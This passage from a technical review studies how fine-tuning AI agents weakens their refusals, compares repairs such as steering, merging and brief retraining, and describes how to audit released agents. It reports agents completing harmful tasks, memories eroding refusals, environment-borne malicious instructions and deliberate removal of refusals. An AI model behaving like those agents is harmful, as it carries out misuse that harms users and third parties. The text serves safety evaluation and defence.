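| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.3% → 4.3% | 4.3% → 13.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.9% → 14.3% | 0.0% → 14.3% |

These are large reductions, though Gemma's figures are consistent with a test of only 14 steps. Some of the benefit may come from the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores the actions that different steering strengths produce at each flagged step so that the system can pick the best one. A developer who can run the larger model could have it block the action instead, which would avoid the broken output.

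The probe classified 95% to 99% of steps correctly when the user's request was malicious, but it did not reliably detect malicious instructions that came from the environment. When Luo and colleagues steered at those steps anyway, attack success fell from 86.7% to 6.7% with no broken output, so the weakness was in detection.

False alarms also add up over a long task. If a probe wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 steps is

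$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 0.33$$

Checking only the user's request would avoid most of these alarms but miss dangers that appear later in the task. A developer should therefore set $\tau$ using complete harmless tasks, including some that sound dangerous. No known study has tested conditional steering on an agent that lost its refusals through fine-tuning.

### Merging and safety vectors

Repairs to the weights take effect once and add no computation while the agent runs. The simplest is to average the agent with its parent:

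$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{agent}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{parent}}=\theta_{\text{parent}}+(1-\lambda)\,\Delta\theta$$

The second form shows that merging shrinks the change made by fine-tuning, so at $\lambda=0.3$ the agent keeps 70% of it. With LoRA, the developer only has to scale down the added matrices, so trying ten values of $\lambda$ takes ten evaluations and no further training.

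Merging helps if raising $\lambda$ restores refusals faster than it reduces skill. It doesn't separate refusals from skill, and at $\lambda=1$ the merged model is just the parent. The Llama web agent's parent refused only 32% of harmful tasks, so merging seems unlikely to make that agent refuse most of them.

The other model in the merge has to be the aligned parent. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that safety scores on a test of toxic language fell when researchers merged aligned models with their pretrained versions, which had no safety training. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) cites evidence that simply adding the weight changes from skill training to an aligned model also makes it less safe. The paper describes SafeMERGE, which tries to limit this problem by merging only selected layers.

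Adding a safety vector takes a different approach. The developer calculates a change in weights associated with safety, $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$, and adds it to the agent:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{agent}}+\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{safe}}$$

One way to get such a vector is to subtract the pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version. That difference also contains everything else the model learned after pretraining, such as how to follow instructions. Subtracting the pretrained weights from a version trained only on safe responses gives a more specific vector.

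A large safety vector can overwrite the agent's new skill. *EnchTable* (2025) therefore scales the vector to about the same length as the change that gave the model its skill. If the safety vector were three times as long as that change, the scaling factor $\alpha$ would be about one third. The method then shrinks the vector further where the two changes interfere most. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) credits a 2024 method by Bhardwaj and colleagues with reversing safety losses from fine-tuning using this general approach. No known test measures how either merging or safety vectors affect an agent's refusals of harmful tasks.

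### Whether safety has directions of its own

Another group of repairs removes the part of the fine-tuning change that falls in supposed safety directions:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{parent}}+\left(I-U_kU_k^{\top}\right)\Delta\theta$$

The formula applies to each weight matrix. The columns of $U_k$ are the $k$ main directions of the difference between the aligned and pretrained weights. Multiplying by $I-U_kU_k^{\top}$ removes those directions from the weight change made by fine-tuning. This works only if those directions contain much of the harm from fine-tuning and little of the skill.

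Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no linear directions specific to safety. They trained five Llama and Qwen chat models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on maths data mixed with 20% harmful examples. Deleting more directions made the models both less harmful and worse at maths. Deleting the supposed safety directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as deleting random ones, but it reduced maths accuracy faster.

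In a second experiment, they trained separate models on maths and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the supposed safety directions. Compared with keeping random directions, this preserved more of the maths model's skill and made the other model more harmful. Any training therefore seems to have a large effect along these directions. Directions from models trained only on safe responses gave similar results.

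The results from Ponkshe and colleagues are strong evidence against repairs that take their directions from such weight differences, but weaker evidence against other ways of protecting refusals. *RefusalGuard*, for example, preserved refusals by protecting internal representations. Ponkshe and colleagues also measured harmfulness only after training on data that contained harmful examples, which an honest developer's trajectories would not include.

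Their finding that the activations of harmful and useful prompts occupy overlapping regions can be compatible with the near-perfect probes of Cao and colleagues. Two groups of points can spread out along the same hundred directions and still differ consistently along one more. A probe needs only that one difference, so the overlap is a weaker objection to conditional steering than to projections of the weights.

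LoRA also restricts the change to a small number of directions, but it does so during training and without identifying which directions affect safety. This restriction evidently delays the loss of safety more than it prevents it. Guo and colleagues found that Llama responded unsafely to 75.4% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, compared with 2.4% after LoRA. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 71.2% with full fine-tuning and 44.8% with LoRA.

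### Retraining on a few refusals

Brief retraining has the best results on chat models, where Guo and colleagues restored refusals with as few as 10 examples. It also did little harm to general ability. After two safety-trained Llama versions were trained on 5,000 Alpaca examples, restoring their refusals raised their MMLU scores by 0.4 to 2.1 points, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA. The one large loss was 10.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

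The same test has not been run on agents. The closest case is Functionary, the finished tool-calling agent that became much safer after training on AgentAlign, but that training took thousands of examples and increased over-refusal. SCOPE needed only 81 refusals, but its developers mixed them into the main training run instead of adding them afterwards.

A developer could mix a few dozen refusals in the agent's own format with ordinary trajectories, so that the agent keeps calling tools, and train on them briefly. Testing a checkpoint every few steps would show whether the agent starts refusing harmful tasks again before it starts refusing harmless ones.

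### Tests on agents and the access each repair needs

| Repair | Tests on agents | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Steering every response | Three fine-tuned web agents, and several tool-calling models without further fine-tuning | The weights, and software that can change activations during generation |
| Conditional steering | Command-line agents without further fine-tuning | The same, plus labelled examples for the probe |
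| Merging with the parent | None known | The weights of the agent and its parent |
| Adding a safety vector | None known | The agent's weights, and usually those of an aligned model and its pretrained version |
| Deleting supposed safety directions | None known | The weights of the agent, its parent and the pretrained model |
| Retraining on a few refusals | Only with larger sets, or with refusals mixed into the main training | The weights, or a service that can train the finished agent further |

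Someone who can only send requests to a hosted agent can't use any of these repairs and has to rely on prompts or a guard model. A team that fine-tunes through a service can usually retrain but may not be able to steer. For a developer with full access to the weights, brief retraining is the most sensible repair to try first, followed by a few values of $\lambda$ if the developer used LoRA. Conditional steering takes more work, since the developer has to tune both the probe and the steering strength, and retune them whenever the weights change.

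## Auditing agent models that others have fine-tuned

Someone who downloads an agent can measure how fine-tuning changed its refusals, without seeing the training data, by giving the same tasks to the agent and to the model it was fine-tuned from. Few researchers have done this with released agents. Their comparisons mostly show some loss of safety, but in several of the comparisons the original model had little or no refusal training to begin with.

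### The audit step by step

1. Trace the parent, using the model card, the host's record of which model this one derives from, and a comparison of the weights. If the parent is itself a fine-tuned agent, also find the last model in the line whose maker trained it to refuse.
2. Read the card for safety data in the training mix and for safety tests. Don't rely on a test whose tasks resemble that safety data.
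3. Collect everything that comes with the agent, including its standing instructions, tool specifications, sampling settings and stored memories.
4. Run the parent and the agent on the same harmful and harmless tasks, with the same prompt and tools. Score tool calls separately from text, and count invalid actions separately from refusals.
5. If the agent's released set-up differs from the one in step 4, test the agent in that set-up too.
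6. Compare the agent with its parent to judge the fine-tuning. To decide whether to deploy it, compare its harmful completion rate with the level the deployer would accept.

An audit should count invalid actions separately because the parent model may not have been trained on the agent's action format. A parent that writes a paragraph where the software expects a click completes no harmful tasks, so it looks safer than it is. Adding an example of the format to both models' prompts can help. Testing the models in chat would avoid the format problem but miss the unsafe tool calls that Gupta found in models that had refused the same requests in chat.

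A released model has fixed weights, so differences between training seeds matter only to someone judging the training recipe, but sampling can still change an audit's results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that the generation temperature affected safety scores, so an auditor should repeat any run above temperature 0.

An audit should cover stored memories because they can weaken refusals without any change to the weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that summarises strategies from past tasks and adds them to its prompt. Without memories, the underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, refused 159 of 160 requests for malicious code. With memories from three rounds of ordinary software tasks, it refused 87. The added text also made the prompt longer, so a run with unrelated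 text of the same length would show how much the memories' content mattered.

### Tracing the parent

An audit of public fine-tunes on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, shows why the first step matters. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B with the Instruct version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The eight models scored an average of 4.9 points lower for safety. Han and Takahashi deliberately included the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B among the eight, although it had never had the Instruct version's safety training.

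Two others probably came from that pretrained model as well. The evidence is in a measure of distance between weights:

$$\delta_W=100\times\frac{\lVert W_{\text{model}}-W_{\text{Instruct}}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{Instruct}}\rVert}$$

Here $W$ is one weight matrix from the middle of the network, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Two function-calling models were 0.9% and 1.3% away from the Instruct version, as expected after light fine-tuning. The pretrained model was 18.3% away, and so were the safety-tuned model Aegis-SFT-DPO and a coding model. This match strongly suggests that all three share a starting point.

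Aegis-SFT-DPO appears to have lost 14 points of safety, but it scores 3 points higher than the pretrained model. Excluding these three models reduces the average safety loss from 4.9 points across all eight to 0.9 across the other five.

An auditor can use the same measure to identify a model's likely parent by calculating its distance from each candidate. The closest candidate is usually the parent, although a long training run or a merge of several models could make the result ambiguous. The calculation doesn't require running any of the models.

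### Function-calling models

No known audit compares the released models of xLAM, ToolACE or Hammer, three families built for function calling, with their parent models. The closest evidence comes from Han and Takahashi, who tested three small function-calling models, including one trained by reinforcement learning on the xLAM and ToolACE datasets. They used 15 public benchmarks and gave every model the same standing instructions to refuse unsafe requests. The table shows the change in score from the parent model, in points. Negative numbers mean a worse score. The last row is a model whose maker deliberately removed its refusals.

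| Model | Safety | Cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B APIGen-FC | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |

The two Llama models show no consistent loss of safety, since each did worse on one of the misuse scores and one of them improved on the other. Their general ability fell much more clearly. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, which was trained on xLAM and ToolACE data, seems much safer than its parent, but it also refused far more harmless requests. It may refuse more requests of every kind when it has no tools. The benchmarks use written prompts instead of live agent tasks, and a model trained to call functions might answer that none is available. An audit with tools could give the opposite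 result.

The model in the last row had its refusals removed, so it should score far below its parent for safety, yet the two differed by only 1.9 points. Either the removal had little effect or the test is poor at detecting lost refusals. The scoring was also noisy. Three language models judged each response, and in a check on responses from repaired models, all three agreed only about 22% of the time. The small changes in the table are therefore weak evidence that function-calling training left refusals intact.

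Han and Takahashi's main aim was a repair for people who have a fine-tuned model but not its training data. They find a direction $v$ in the parent's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then change the fine-tuned model's weight matrices by

$$\Delta W=\lambda\,v\,(v^{\top}W)$$

With $v$ of length 1 and $\lambda=0.2$, this strengthens the part of each matrix's output along $v$ by 20%. In their preferred version, each layer has its own direction. The same patch works for any model with the same parent, and a developer can remove it later. On average, it raised the Llama models' safety scores by 8.5 points and lowered their acceptance of harmless requests by 2.1 points. On larger Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6 points. The safety gain for the small models could disappear or reverse when a single judge scored the responses,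 so anyone who tries the patch should repeat the audit with tools.

### Models that generate their own training tasks

Shao and colleagues tested released models from three projects in which a model helps to create its own training tasks. In Absolute-Zero, one model invents coding problems and learns by solving them, and a Python program checks the answers. The table compares four Absolute-Zero models with the models they were trained from. For the first three tests, it shows the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge rated safe, and for RedCode-Gen, it shows the share of malicious coding requests that the models refused.

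| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B Base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

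Every score fell. HarmBench has only 400 requests, so a 5-point drop there could be due to chance, but SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000, and its drops are too large to be due to chance. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training for the 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

However, these results come from Base and Coder models, not the Instruct versions that Qwen had trained to refuse, so they are not evidence about aligned models. A pretrained model can still give "safe" responses, either because it imitates refusals in its training text or because its answer is useless. Part of the decline on the first three tests may therefore come from greater competence. The result on RedCode-Gen is harder to explain this way, because its score counts only clear refusals. These fell from 50 of 160 requests to 1 for the smaller Coder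 model, and from 52 to 8 for the larger one.

The second project, AgentGen, is closer to the case of an honest developer. Its creators fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an aligned model, on trajectories from planning tasks that a language model had generated. Shao and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model's safety rate fell on the 2,000 cases of Agent-SafetyBench, but they show this in a chart, not in their results table. Some of the fall may come from careless tool use rather than fewer refusals.

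The third, SEAgent, operates a desktop computer and practises on tasks that get harder as it improves. Its parent, UI-TARS-7B-DPO, was already a computer-use agent, so this comparison measures only the effect of the latest round of training. On 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety test for computer-use agents, SEAgent completed the unsafe action in 55.3%, compared with 39.5% for its parent. In one case, a user wanted to startle viewers by inserting a horrific picture into an ordinary video. The parent refused, but SEAgent opened an image editor and began the task.

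If all 140 cases counted in both runs, the 16-point rise has a margin of error of about 12 points. But the percentages for individual categories show that the two runs did not score the same number of cases. For phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2%, which fits 2 of 11 cases, to 71.4%, which fits 5 of 7 or 10 of 14. The only total up to 140 that could produce both percentages is 77, which is more than half of all the cases. An auditor should compare only cases that ran properly for both models.

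### Computer-use agents with almost no refusals

Many released computer-use agents score very badly on safety tests. When Kang and colleagues evaluated SCOPE, they also ran other models on the 300 OS-BLIND tasks, in which an ordinary instruction leads to danger.

| Model | OSWorld task success | OS-BLIND attack avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-7B | 28.9% | 1.7% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 34.8% | 1.0% |
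| OpenCUA-72B | 45.0% | 2.3% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 6.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 56.7% | 2.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.5% | 5.0% |
| ComputerRL | 48.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general model) | 33.9% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (general model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus (general model) | 73.3% | 5.0% |

The table doesn't compare the specialised agents with the models they were fine-tuned from, so it can't show whether agent fine-tuning made them less cautious. The general models also avoided few attacks, which leaves little room for fine-tuning to have lowered the scores. The figures are still a good reason not to deploy the agents without other protection.

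Phone agents raise the same problem. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) reports that AutoGLM-Phone, two GUI-Owl-1.5 models and UI-TARS-1.5-7B refused none of its misuse tasks, but Qwen3.5-Plus, a large general model, refused only 2.2% of them at the first step. In *SafeArena* (2025), an earlier test on websites, Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused harmful requests even when they contained offensive language, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6%. If an agent was built on an open model that refused this rarely, fine-tuning may have removed almost no refusals.

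An auditor can learn more about such an agent by telling it about the danger. *SEAM* describes tests that add one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction. With that warning, general models took the harmful action in 1% to 22% of tasks, far less often than without it, but two computer-use agents still took it in 51% and 72%. The agent at 51%, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, had a rate of 46% without the warning, so the warning made no clear difference. A failure to notice the hazard therefore can't fully explain that agent's behaviour. Running the same test on the general model it was fine-tuned from would show whether that model heeded such warnings before agent training.

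Specialised agents can still refuse most harmful tasks. *Fara-7B* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Fara-7B refused 94.2% of tasks from AgentHarm, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B refused 3.8%. On WebTailBench-Refusals, a set of 111 harmful web tasks that Microsoft wrote, Fara-7B refused 81.9% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B refused 5.4%.

### What model cards disclose

A model card, the page on which a developer describes a model, is useful for finding the parent model, but most contain little information about safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had fields about safety, but these fields often contained only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, without describing a test or its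 results. Cards also rarely explained how other models had influenced the training data. The number of downloads did not predict how thoroughly a card covered these subjects.

Cards for smaller fine-tunes disclose even less. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 models derived from four small open models and kept about 1,300 whose cards contained words related to fine-tuning or safety. They used a language model to read those cards and found that 362 identified the training dataset and 147 (11%) described a safety aim or measure. The share describing safety is probably lower among all 2,688 models, because the word search favoured informative cards. A safety note isn't always reassuring, since some say that the maker removed the model's refusals. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which covers 100 cards, reports that many mention safety evaluation but few describe it in depth.

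The report on Fara-1.5 by Awadallah and colleagues is much more informative. It names the parent models, describes the safety data and gives a refusal rate of 100% on WebTailBench-Refusals. But the team created some of the training refusals by rewording tasks from that test, so the result shows that the models learned to refuse those kinds of tasks and may overstate how well they handle unfamiliar ones. The report also compares the agents' safety with that of Fara-7B rather than their Qwen3.5 parents, so it doesn't show how fine-tuning changed their refusals.

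A useful model card for an agent would give the parent model's exact name and version, the source of the trajectories, any safety examples, and the tests those examples resemble. It would include safety test results for the parent and the agent. A buyer can ask for this information before starting an audit.

### What a service or host can check

A company that offers fine-tuning can screen a customer's training file for harmful content, which can stop some deliberate misuse. But screening is designed to let harmless trajectories through, and the chat examples that weakened refusals in *Safety Offset Learning* also passed screening. The company has to test the trained model to detect this kind of damage.

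*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a fuller check that a service could run. An AI agent receives the training file and access to the model before and after fine-tuning, uses tools to examine them, and rates the risk from 0 to 10. It checks whether the fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers are specific enough to be dangerous, and whether it responds harmfully to innocent requests. The method is meant to catch customers who try to remove a model's safeguards. Comparing the two models can also reveal accidental damage, but if the fine-tuned model is an agent, both models would need to have tools during the check.

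A fine-tuning service is well placed to compare an agent's safety with that of its parent model because it knows which model the parent is and can already run both. It usually doesn't know what tools and instructions the customer will use, so it could run a standard set of agent tasks and let the customer add others. It should report both models' results. Customers who rely on a provider's safety checks should ask whether the checks cover the trained model or only the training file, and whether they include tool calls.

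A host such as Hugging Face typically has a model's weights and the uploader's statement of which model they came from, but not the full training data. It could compare the weights with those of the stated parent model, which takes little computing, and warn users if they don't match. Running every model would take far more. Han and Takahashi counted more than 3,300 models derived from Llama-3.1-8B alone in their census, so a host might run the most-downloaded agents first.

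### Duties of those who modify a model

Two recent laws, the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, require some developers to disclose safety risks. Chae and colleagues point out that the relevant parts of these laws mainly apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The thresholds are $10^{25}$ operations in the EU and $10^{26}$ in California.

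Agent fine-tuning by itself normally falls far below both thresholds. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per training token, so training a 9-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about $5\times10^{19}$ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. This doesn't settle what the law requires of someone who modifies a model already above the threshold. Other rules may apply to an agent of any size because of its use, for example in medicine or lending. A company should check both points for each country where it offers the agent.

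The parent model's licence can impose duties. Some licences, including Llama's, contain an acceptable-use policy, and 17.8% of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined had custom licences of this kind. Another 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which impose few such restrictions. More than one licence can apply to the same model. For example, DeepSeek's distilled models, which it made by further training other companies' models, are subject to both the MIT licence and the original model's licence. A developer therefore has to trace the parent for legal reasons as well, and check every licence in the chain before releasing an agent.
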